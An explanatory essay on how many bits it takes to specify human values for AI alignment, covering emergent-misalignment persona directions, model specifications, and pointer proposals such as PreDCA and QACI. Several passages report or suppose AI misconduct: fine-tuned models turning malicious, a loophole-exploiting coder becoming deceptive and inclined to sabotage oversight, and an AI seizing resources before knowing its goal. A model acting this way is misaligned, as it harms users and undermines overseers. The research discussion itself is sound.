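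These lengths fell sharply after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Olmo3, a model with seven billion weights, needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million bits for instruction following. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. Post-training had put the missing information into the model itself, which these lengths don't include. That information had to come from the training data, which amounted to 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). As the group points out, this data included training data for both tests, which may explain part of the fall.

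### What these lengths leave out

All the measured lengths are upper bounds. They count only the finished programs and omit the work of finding them, which for the mathematics programs involved a pool of 395,000 training examples.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of bits needed to store a learned change can differ from the number of bits of feedback used to learn it. The researchers trained only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes (208 bits), and raised the accuracy of a model with about seven billion weights from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems. The training signal was whether each attempted answer was right or wrong, so each attempt supplied at most one bit. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the feedback could carry up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the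 13 numbers store. The researchers also tried several training settings and kept the best. The model may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make this an easy case.

When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers to copy written solutions, the model reached only 83%. They suggest that copying forces a model to store every detail of a solution, relevant or not, while a reward depends only on what affects the outcome. If so, the extra bits in a demonstration can hinder a learner with little room to store them.

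The figure of 10⁷ bits for instruction following comes from a test of whether answers obey rules that a short script can check, so it is not an estimate of K(values given the model). The test asks for something like an explanation of a concept and adds a rule such as "do not use commas" or "use only lowercase". Under the first rule, an answer that gives a suicidal reader dangerous advice gets full marks if it contains no commas. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call their models "adapted" rather than "aligned" to prevent confusion with AI safety.

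Even a perfect score would be an average over ordinary questions, which is too weak a guarantee for an AI that optimises hard. Human values also have no agreed scoring script, so nobody could run the same experiment on them.

The program does not need to store each rule, though, because the rule is part of the question. Either most of the ten million bits are used to make a text predictor reliably do what the question asks, or the programs are much longer than they need to be.

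### Twenty billion demonstrations

Feedback may also be easier to learn from if values vary along only a few dimensions. *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* supports this with a calculation from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their learner watches an expert and tries to match the expert's performance on the expert's own reward, which it isn't told. Abbeel and Ng assume that this reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1 at every moment, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For a driver, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something.

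The learner estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time, then looks for behaviour that accumulates the same amounts. Moments further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. The learner comes within ε of the expert's total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

The proof bounds the chance that the average for any one feature is far off, then adds these bounds over the k features. That sum puts k inside the logarithm. The other k appears because Abbeel and Ng measure the total error as a straight-line distance, which can be up to √k times the largest single error.

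The post sets ε to 0.1, δ to 0.05 and γ to 0.99, so about a hundred steps matter. With 10 features, the formula gives 2 × 10⁷ × ln 400, or 120 million demonstrations. With 1,000, it gives 2 × 10⁹ × ln 40,000, or 21 billion. The post concludes that learning complex values is hopeless if we "need at least 20 billion samples".

But Abbeel and Ng's theorem states that this many demonstrations "suffices". It does not show that fewer would fail. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, later proved a guarantee for a similar learner that needs far fewer when there are many features. If every approximation in their method is exact, their condition is

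m ≥ (18 / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

The k outside the logarithm disappears because the weights add up to at most one. The error in the total reward therefore can't exceed the largest error in a single feature, so the factor of √k isn't needed. Syed and Schapire believe the same saving applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. At γ = 0.99 the total reward can reach 100, so ε = 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1%. A tolerance of 10% would mean ε = 10, which would make every figure 10,000 times smaller.

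| Formula and tolerance | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 0.1% (the post's figures) | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, 0.1% | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |
| Syed and Schapire, 10% | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

So 21 billion demonstrations are not necessary, and the post's case for low-dimensional values is much weaker, because a hundredfold increase in features less than doubles the number of demonstrations required. Even the smaller numbers may be far too high. In a test on a simulated grid with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's learner approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while their formula with the post's settings gives a billion. In a driving simulator, the learner imitated five styles from two minutes of driving each, including careful driving and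 hitting as many cars as possible.

The calculation assumes that the learner already has its features, and this assumption matters more than any of these corrections. "How fair is this?" is a much harder feature to program than "is the car in the left lane?". A thousand weights at ten bits each take only 10,000 bits, but the programs for a thousand moral features might be enormous. The calculation therefore covers only K(values given the features). Language models are the most promising source of such features.

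### A few directions for good and bad conduct

A language model represents its current state as a list of several thousand numbers while it processes text. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list, and researchers can steer a model by adding or subtracting the pattern. Several groups have found that a few directions strongly influence whether a model behaves well.

Much of this evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. The first example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after researchers trained it to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They then steered the model with each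 of the thousand features whose activity had risen most after the bad training.

Ten features strongly controlled the misconduct, and the most effective one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding it made the ordinary model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the malice. Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits, plus a few more for the sign and strength.

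In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that such a structure exists before any bad training. Nadaf had a model read identical answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and extracted the few directions (out of 5,120 dimensions) along which the two readings differed most. Blocking these directions throughout bad training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The experiments covered only one model, and blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad habit in its training data, not just from generalizing it.

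Other results are less simple. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten components hold only 60% to 70% of the information about misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, trained on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with about the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The overall rate is therefore not enough to choose a correction, since an AI that flatters needs a different one from an AI that discriminates.

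Some researchers reject the idea of a general direction for misconduct. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions that different bad datasets produce, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice to try to repair it, its misconduct increased. They could also predict where misconduct would appear from how close a question was, in the original model, to the bad training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise finds no single "evilness" direction across its datasets.

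Both sides could be partly right. Nadaf's shared structure includes code, but that structure comes from a model reading about reckless speakers, while Li and colleagues extract their directions from models after bad training. It seems safe to conclude that a few directions can have large effects on gross misconduct, but one direction probably doesn't account for all of it.

Studies of preferences deal with ordinary disagreement between people rather than malice. *LoRe* (2025) models each person's preferences as a mixture of a few basic reward functions, so a handful of comparisons is enough to set the mixture for a new person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested a related method on two large preference datasets that record who made each choice. On one of them, a direction common to all users raised accuracy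 on new pairs from 64% to 67%. Adding an adjustment for each user changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *LoRe* did worse than the reward model it started from, and its developers have told Eldagla's group that a data-processing bug affected the higher figures published for *LoRe*.

This helps anyone who wants a short description of shared preferences, but it does not show that individual differences are small. The method recovered personal preferences that Eldagla and colleagues planted in artificial data, but it might miss ones that are weaker or encoded differently. A direction that predicts two-thirds of choices also falls far short of specifying anyone's values.

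### Short only because the model has the concept

A participant in the discussion of the bottleneck post objected that a single number along the "elephant" direction would mean nothing to an alien, and that the same holds for goodness. The participant concluded that the number of directions that mark goodness in a trained model does not determine how much data a mind needs to learn about goodness in the first place, because a child or an untrained network has no such direction to adjust.

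The participant on the other side accepted that the direction relies on the rest of the model and proposed measuring what it relies on. If we could find what fraction of a model's weights deals with goodness, that fraction would be the real length of the concept. The measurement would be valuable but hard to define. For example, the concept of cruelty depends on those of pain and intention, and it is unclear how much of a model's knowledge of animals or medicine should also count as part of cruelty.

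Work on where the directions come from supports the objection. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The model had learned to represent wickedness from people's extensive writing about it, so a few bits were later enough to bring it out.

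The objection applies to K(values) but not to K(values given the model), which is the description length that matters to a builder who already has the model.

### Written specifications as pointers

Developers now describe the conduct they want in long documents. These documents use pointers, which are short specifications that pick out values by saying where to find them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) expresses the hope that the makers of AI models can help them "embody the best in humanity". That phrase is 27 characters long, or about 27 bits at the earlier rate of one bit per character. A reader with no idea what people admire in one another would learn almost nothing from it.

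The whole constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). English averages about four characters per token, so this is around 140,000 characters, or 140,000 bits (17.5 kilobytes) at one bit per character. A rater who is right 73% of the time would need nearly 900,000 comparisons to supply that many bits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's counterpart to the constitution, as its formal framework for model behaviour. At five characters per word and one bit per character, even a specification as long as a 100,000-word book would take only 500,000 bits, or about 63 kilobytes.

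Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards giving reasons and leaving more to the model's judgement. Anthropic's constitution now explains the thinking behind its principles, where earlier versions listed separate rules (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude*, 2026). It still has some fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance. Such a specification saves bits by relying more on what the model already understands. It also makes any misunderstanding in the model more serious, because fewer explicit rules contradict it.

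According to InfoQ, Anthropic uses the constitution during training to generate example conversations, rankings of responses and guidance for particular situations, then trains the model on this material. Like other AI-written labels, the material adds no information about what Anthropic wants beyond what is already in the constitution and the choice of situations. Its purpose is to make that information affect what the model does.

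Willison also recounts how Richard Weiss got an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to recite much of a document about its values that was not in its instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. For that model, the text's conditional description length was therefore close to the length of Weiss's prompts. The model's ability to recite the document is not, by itself, evidence that it acted accordingly.

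### From knowing values to acting on them

A program that prompts a language model with "Which of these outcomes would be better?" and returns the answer might take a few thousand bits. Its length is an upper bound on the description length of the model's moral judgements, given the model. To build an AI that cares about those judgements, somebody would still have to connect them to what the AI does, and an AI that maximised the model's verdict would run into Goodhart's law.

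Training is the usual way to make the connection, but a concept that takes few bits to name in Python may still be hard to install this way. For example, blocking Nadaf's directions in the model's activity during training prevented misalignment, but blocking the corresponding part of each weight update had no effect. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of an already trained model also failed, and in one, the structure re-formed inside the part of the model that Nadaf had cleared.

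Wang and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence. They produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer, and concluded that general misconduct is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Training on 200 good examples was enough to undo the misalignment that insecure code had caused. If good conduct is as easy to reach as bad, a modest amount of feedback could bring a model much closer to it, though conduct restored with so few examples may be just as easy to lose. They also trained a model that exploited loopholes in real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight but not broadly malicious, so a check for general malice could miss these changes.

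The harder cases are near misses, concepts that agree with the intended one on almost everything people ask about, such as "what raters approve" or "what sounds right to an educated reader." Suppose a model represents a million candidates, all equally likely at first. Picking the right one takes 20 bits, which one short sentence or twenty well-chosen, error-free verdicts could provide.

Ordinary comparisons can provide bits that favour the wrong candidate. Suppose that under one hypothesis the rater picks the better output four times in five, and under a second the rater picks the more convincing output four times in five. When the better output is also the more convincing one, both hypotheses make the same prediction, so the comparison doesn't help the learner choose between them. Now suppose the worse output is more convincing and fools the rater four times in five. Each time the rater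 is fooled, the second hypothesis gains two bits on the first, because it gave that answer a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2. Each time the rater isn't fooled, the first gains two bits. On average, the second hypothesis gains 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 bits per pair. After 100 such pairs it is ahead by about 120 bits, a factor of about 10³⁶.

A written instruction could distinguish what is good from what raters approve of. "Do what is good, even where raters would not approve" takes about 50 bits, and a language model probably already has both concepts, because people have written so much about the difference between being right and being popular. But if training then rewards whatever raters approve of, it works against the instruction in the cases where the two concepts differ.

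People can correct this by slowly checking some answers in cases where a convincing answer is likely to be wrong, and giving those verdicts priority over the quick ones. A few hundred such verdicts might help more than millions of ordinary comparisons. This works only where somebody can eventually find out the truth, which nobody can in the example of the diamond and the fooled camera.

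## Saving bits by pointing at the brain's own value machinery

A language model learns about goodness from what people write, so a pointer that relies on the model's concepts also inherits its misunderstandings. Another proposal is to point at people directly. Every adult has a mechanism that finds some outcomes good and others bad, so a specification might be "whatever that mechanism computes", leaving the AI to study the mechanism. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a version for one person whose preferences have no simple description. It defines the value of a world as how good that person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The definition is one sentence long, but making "that person", "judge" and "idealised" exact takes more bits.

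### The cost of a pointer

If the AI already has a detailed model of the world, the cost of a pointer has three parts:

K(values given the world model) ≤ K(person given the world model) + K(process given the person) + K(extension rule given the process) + a small constant

The pointer has to locate a person and specify which process in that person's brain counts as valuing and how to extend that process's judgments to new cases.

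Locating the person takes few bits. If the AI's model already represents individual people, picking one out of eight billion takes 33 bits. If the model contains only particles and fields, the pointer must give coordinates in space and time. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and one second of its history takes another 59. About 330 bits are enough, provided the model contains a single definite history.

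Identifying which process counts is harder, because several processes in a brain could be described as valuing. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and then receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An AI that served the process that controls the child's hand would give the child fewer treats. Psychologists also distinguish wanting, which resembles craving, from liking, which resembles enjoyment, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. A drug addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it.

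The extension rule matters because the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. An AI with only people's earlier judgements about trespass might have grounded every flight. To reach the court's answer, it would have needed to know why people cared about owning land.

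Sotala suggests that an AI unsure about a scenario could model how much reward a person would get from living in it, and so predict how they would come to value it. With this rule alone, the AI would approve of addictive drugs. Sotala therefore has the AI also check whether the person, with their present values, would approve of its actions, which should rule out rewriting the person's brain. Even then, the result may depend on the order in which the person faces moral dilemmas, because an intuition that loses in one dilemma may be weaker in the next. The rule would have to fix the order or specify how to combine the different results.

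### Drives and learned values

In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, a talk on brain-like AI, Steve Byrnes divides the brain according to whether its parts "learn from scratch". Like a blank flash drive or a neural network with random starting weights, a part that learns from scratch is useless at first and becomes useful only through learning. Byrnes hypothesizes that 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. The main exceptions are the steering circuits, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which do useful work from birth. At 4% of a 1.3-litre brain, they would occupy about 50 millilitres. Byrnes reports that a few neuroscientists agree with the hypothesis, a few disagree, and many have never considered it.

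The steering circuits regulate the heartbeat, keep people breathing while they sleep, and send reward signals to the learning parts. When a child touches a hot stove, the steering circuits send a negative reward, and later even the thought of touching the stove may be unpleasant. Byrnes compares the steering circuits to the code in AlphaZero that checks for checkmate. That code determines what the rest of the program learns to do, though it contains no strategy.

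Sotala's definition places human values in the brain's learning parts. Reinforcement learning distinguishes the reward a learner receives now from the value of a situation, which is the reward the learner can expect to follow from it. A learner's estimates of these values make up its value function. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The brain would encode the value of each concept at least partly as affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with it.

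This explains several familiar facts about affect. It spreads from one concept to related ones, so someone who is assaulted may come to dread the street where it happened. Affect also depends on the state of the body. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before they taste it again and find that they now like it. Affect toward something can also outlast the reward that produced it, and the person then values that thing for its own sake.

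If Sotala is right, the steering circuits help produce a person's values but do not contain them, so they hold nothing about landownership, for example. A pointer to existing values would have to pick out the learned concepts and the affect attached to them, and Sotala's framework is not yet precise enough for that. Sotala accepts that the framework makes no new testable predictions so far and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. The brain may also have several reinforcement learning systems, and Sotala focuses on liking instead of wanting because of an intuition that needs more research.

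### How much the genome can specify

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that innate circuits cannot refer directly to learned concepts. His argument begins with a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained AI will probably have a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which of its internal numbers will represent that concept. The designer therefore can't write code in advance that reads how many trees the AI believes there are.

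Turner thinks the genome has the same problem. The cortex probably starts random, and even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. DNA therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, sunk costs or cheating on a partner. The senses are an exception, because their signals arrive at predictable places. DNA could connect a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have the detector trigger reward. Mice apparently have an innate circuit of this kind that makes them flee an expanding dark shape overhead.

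Learned concepts might still settle in predictable places in the brain, and DNA could then specify those locations. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would probably miss it in blind people, yet blind people care about others too.

Turner raised the estimated probability that the genome has access to several interesting mental events from 4% to 8%, then lowered it to 3%. The estimate rose to 30% in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns about a topic to a chosen part of the network. If evolution had found something similar, the genome would encode roughly where in the brain those events occur.

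Another objection is that the genome doesn't need to encode where a concept is in the brain. The steering circuits evolved before the modern cortex, and newer brain areas learn partly by predicting the older circuits' signals. If the older circuits respond to pain and sudden threats, for example, the cortex can learn to predict these responses, and then merely imagining an armed stranger sets off a fear reaction. Learning finds the neurons that predict the innate circuit's signal. Turner agreed that the argument should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

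The mechanism seems plausible for concepts that regularly come before something an innate circuit can detect, such as a blow or a smile. It is less plausible for sunk costs, which aren't tied to any particular sight or bodily feeling. The genome may therefore have indirect access to many concepts about danger and other people, but little access to the rest.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes steering circuits that look very complex, whereas Turner infers that the innate machinery must be relatively simple. Recent atlases of the mouse brain identify thousands of distinct types of neuron, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko suggest that the cortex and other learning regions grow by repeating the same few modules, while the steering circuits grow by adding new cell types for new jobs.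 Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring breathing so that food stays out of the airway.

Some of these circuits matter directly for human values. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itching, nausea and a feeling of social isolation by stimulating specific groups of cells. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus in human patients has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. Chen and Macosko conclude that the steering circuits work as a reward function with many dimensions. That conclusion fits poorly with the proposal that about ten dimensions drive most behaviour.

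The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Turner argues that there are limits on what each innate circuit can refer to, while Chen and Macosko count the circuits. A program with thousands of short rules can be long even if no rule mentions justice or debt.

For a rough estimate of the length, suppose the human steering circuits have 3,000 cell types, each connecting to 20 others. Naming one of 3,000 types takes about 12 bits, and the sign and strength of the connection might take 5 more, so each type's connections take 340 bits. If describing how each type responds to its inputs takes another 300 bits, the total is about 1.9 million bits, or 240 kilobytes. The atlases support only the order of magnitude of the number of types, and the other figures are guesses. The total is well below Worden's disputed cap of 10 million bits on the inborn design of an animal brain.

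### Copying the drives or the people

An AI with a copy of the steering circuits would at best be a new learner with human-like drives. What it came to value would depend on its upbringing, and it would not have the values of anyone now alive. Sotala cites evidence that living in a culture between the ages of about 9 and 15 can make some of its norms feel obvious for life. Children in Orissa, India, for example, grow up with rules about purity, such as how far into a temple each person may go, and ideas of sacredness may later feel natural to them as a result. If they had grown up elsewhere, the same steering circuits would have helped to produce different values.

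An AI would also have a very different life from any child. It might have no body and be able to copy itself or edit its own memory. Chen and Macosko use caribou to show how an innate drive can fail when conditions change. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. The warming climate has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. A human drive for social approval might have equally odd effects in an AI that could create a million admirers.

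Copying only some of the steering circuits could be worse than copying none. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that a brain can be intelligent without the usual compassion. Developers would need to include a curiosity drive to get a capable learner, but they could leave out the social instincts. Nobody yet understands those instincts well enough to code them. The strength of each drive may also vary greatly between people, so a copy with the right circuits but a few wrong settings could still lack compassion.

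The table compares the bits needed to copy the drives with the bits needed to specify an existing person.

| What the developers specify | Bits | What the AI gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering circuits | About 2 million by the rough count, or up to 10 million by Worden's cap | Human-like drives | A learning algorithm and an upbringing |
| One person's inborn and remembered information | About 7.2 billion | That person's values, if the memory estimate is complete | A way to simulate the person, and an extension rule |
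| A copy of an adult brain | 200 trillion or more | That person's verdicts | A computer that can run the brain, and an extension rule |
| A pointer to a living person | 33, plus an unknown number for the process and the extension rule | That person's values, if the pointer is right | A world model that contains the person in enough detail |

Copying the drives takes at least 700 times fewer bits than writing down one person's information, because it leaves out everything the person has learned. The pointer takes fewer bits because the AI collects the missing information itself. Developers who want the values of existing people would therefore do better with a pointer, if they could specify the process and the extension rule exactly.

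### Finding an agent's goal by a formula

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, has tried to define all three parts mathematically. Her proposal is called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It then classifies them to pick out the likely user, and rejects any account of the world in which a hostile precursor is running a simulation to deceive it. Finally, it works out the utility function the user had just before the AI existed and acts to maximise that, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind.

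The last step relies on a formula for how probable it is that an agent has a utility function U:

probability of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well on U as the agent's policy)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The numerator gives more weight to short utility functions, and the denominator gives more weight to functions that the agent serves unusually well. Let g be minus the base-2 logarithm of the denominator. The formula ranks utility functions by the score g − K(U), measured in bits. If only one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ serves a function as well as the agent does, g is 1,000. If the function takes 300 bits to describe, its score is 700. The formula also keeps the AI from treating furniture as an agent. A table perfectly satisfies a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but the function must include a complete description of the table, so K(U)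 cancels out the high g.

The formula rules out several of the absurd interpretations of the man who overeats. If he wants nothing, all policies do equally well, so g is zero. If he wants the opposite of what he seems to want, nearly every policy does better than his, so g is close to zero. The formula excludes these cases because it relies on the normative assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want, which takes very few bits.

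A function that encodes a copy of the person's brain is a more serious problem. It could give one point for acting exactly as the brain would, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a random policy chooses each action uniformly from a million options. Each step that matches the person then adds 20 bits to g, while the length of the copy stays the same. If the copy takes 7.2 billion bits, its score turns positive after 360 million steps, or about 17 years of waking life at one step a second. Ordinary goals gain fewer bits per step whenever several actions serve them equally well, so the copy eventually overtakes them, and the AI would conclude that the person wants to do exactly what they already do.

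Defenders reply that the random policies should come from a simplicity prior. The chance of drawing the person's own policy π is then at least about 2^(−K(π)), so g is at most K(π) plus a small constant for any function. The copy takes about K(π) bits to describe, so its score is never much above zero. A shorter function beats the copy if it explains more bits of the person's success than it contains.

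This answers the objection, but the formula then includes a detail of someone's values only if the detail explains enough of their behaviour. A detail that takes 100 bits to describe has to raise g by more than 100 bits. A critic of PreDCA compared two functions. The first rewards happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain, and the second rewards happiness that people would endorse on reflection, which excludes keeping their brains in vats. Ordinary human behaviour may serve both about equally well, since nobody has been able to choose whether to keep brains in vats. If the second function takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the formula makes it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable.

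Kosoy hopes the right version of the formula would recover what people want despite their mistaken beliefs. In one of her examples, a person in a hurry takes a homeopathic pill, but given time to think, takes whichever pill the evidence supports. The best explanation is that the person wants the pill that works. Christiano doubts this generalises. He asks what values the formula would assign to a committee whose members have not yet reached a compromise, and suspects that the only way to find out what the committee wants is to predict how it would deliberate.

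Kosoy lists weaknesses in her proposal. The definition of a precursor may have major holes, and she has no concrete plan for the classifier. Once the AI was confident that it had found its user, it would defer to people only as far as the inferred utility function required. The underlying theory also holds that running an extra computation can never make an outcome worse. This seems to conflict with what people want, since most people would not want anyone to run a simulation of a person in agony. Neither K(U) nor the probability in the denominator is computable in general, so a real AI would have to estimate both.

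### A hypothetical person with unlimited time

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, builds the deliberation into the definition of the goal. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying values through a process that would find them. Christiano does not consider this version an adequate solution, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

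1. The developers record detailed data from one person's brain.
2. The definition specifies a search for a model that explains the data, and treats that model as the person.
3. It places the person in a virtual environment with an idealised computer that has unlimited power.
4. The person thinks for as long as necessary, with whatever help they can create, and finally outputs a number that says how well things have gone in the real world.
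5. The AI acts in the real world to make that number as high as possible.

No real computer could run this program, but the AI only has to reason about what the program would output. People can already do this to some extent. For example, they can predict that the person would almost certainly give a low number to a world full of torture.

Readers raised several objections when Christiano introduced the idea on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*. One was that someone alone in a box for a hundred years might become resentful or mentally ill and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community of simulated colleagues. But this would be difficult too, and the person would have to keep everyone's values from drifting in the process. With unlimited computing power, they might also create a perfect companion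 and never work on the problem. Christiano conceded that values could change along the way. A person who realised that they were in a hypothetical situation might start to care more about hypothetical people.

The last possibility could be disastrous for everyone else. If human values are largely selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to serve them and ignore the biological humans who built it. Another reader worried that the AI might influence the answer, because a person in the simulation who tried to predict its behaviour might be swayed by what it would do and define a goal that was easy to maximise. One reply was that the simulation should take no input from the AI, and that the people inside should avoid modelling it until they knew how to do so safely. This would probably help, but it relies on their good judgement from the start.

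Besides the person to ask, the pointer must therefore specify a starting environment, safeguards against endless loops, and enough help for the person to stay sane. These additions might take only a few thousand bits, but no one can test whether those bits are the right ones.

### Locating a person by a file

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, specifies an AI's goal without brain data. A person receives a file with a question in it, works for a fixed interval, and saves a second file with an answer. This has to happen only once in reality. The AI's goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question. The person can also write questions for other hypothetical intervals, and many short intervals could add up to a long period of reflection. The AI cannot tamper with the real interval because it is over before the AI starts.

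The two files mainly serve as coordinates. The research page *the QACI alignment plan* treats finding them in a model of the world as a separate research question, the blob location problem. Suppose the question file contains n random bits. With 2³³⁰ places and times to look, and up to 2ᴸ reading rules that are L bits long, the expected number of accidental matches is at most

2^(330 + L − n)

For a file of 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, this is far below one for any reading rule of up to about 9,600 bits. Chance matches are therefore easy to avoid, but copies are not. The same file may exist in the computer's memory, on a backup disk and in a distant simulation built to mislead the AI. Replacing the file on the backup disk would not change what the person reads.

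*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* tries to solve this by splitting a world into the file and everything else, which gives one rule for reading the file in other possible worlds and another for replacing its contents. According to the sketch, the reading rule would in practice return garbage in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that, with matching rules for the question and the answer, the rare successes will outweigh the noise. Random garbage might well cancel out, but garbage with a common pattern would not, and an AI that optimised hard would follow that pattern.

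Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, have since written out the full goal as mathematics and believe that most of the critical details are in place. Orthogonal, the research organisation behind the project, regards a formal goal as half of its plan. The other half is to design an AI that can be given such a goal and pursue it, unlike current systems, which acquire their goals through training. One critic argues that an AI would become dangerous long before it was powerful enough to follow QACI.

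### The work a pointer leaves for the AI

A pointer saves bits by leaving the AI to get the missing information elsewhere, which it may be unable to do. One reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* showed this by changing Christiano's definition so that the AI receives a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data itself. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. If the hash is long enough to match only the right data, the definition still picks out exactly the same person and values, but the AI could not work out from the definition that the person would object to torture.

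The hashed and unhashed definitions have the same meaning, and hashing saves few bits, if any. If there are 2ⁿ equally plausible sets of brain data, a hash much shorter than n bits would match many of them. The two definitions differ only in how much computation they take to use. K doesn't measure computation, so a short pointer could be useless in practice.

Christiano had already suggested that the AI could learn about the definition by watching people or asking them. This would work if the AI recognised that the person in the definition resembled the people around it. The reader who proposed the hash did not see how asking could help, because people could not answer the AI's questions about torture without a formal definition. Language models have since made this part of the problem easier, because they can discuss torture without one. But this relies on the model's own concepts, which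 the pointer was supposed to avoid. Christiano later acknowledged a basic concern that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about so abstract a goal.

An AI might also do harm before it can work out its goal. More computing power and more data about people would help it find out what it should value, so it might take over resources that people need and learn only afterwards that they objected.

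Collecting the data could be slow as well. If people's actions convey about 10 bits a second, 7.2 billion bits would take at least 23 years of uninterrupted behaviour to collect. Much of this information is inborn and nearly the same in everyone, so the AI could learn it from many people at once. The remaining billion or so bits of one person's memories would still take more than three years. A detailed brain scan could be much faster, but the AI would have to work out which parts of the scan matter for that person's values.

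Small errors in a pointer can be harmless or disastrous, depending on where they occur. One wrong bit in the 33 that identify a living person would identify somebody else, who probably also wants to stay alive, see their friends and avoid pain. An equally small error in specifying the process could pick out the reward signal instead of the person's judgement about outcomes. An AI that maximised the signal might stimulate the person's brain directly, even if the person strongly objected. People could catch some errors of this kind by testing the pointer on familiar cases, such as the child who points at the five treats. But these tests would not distinguish the chemical version of happiness from the one that people would endorse, because the two lead to different actions only when options such as the vats become available.
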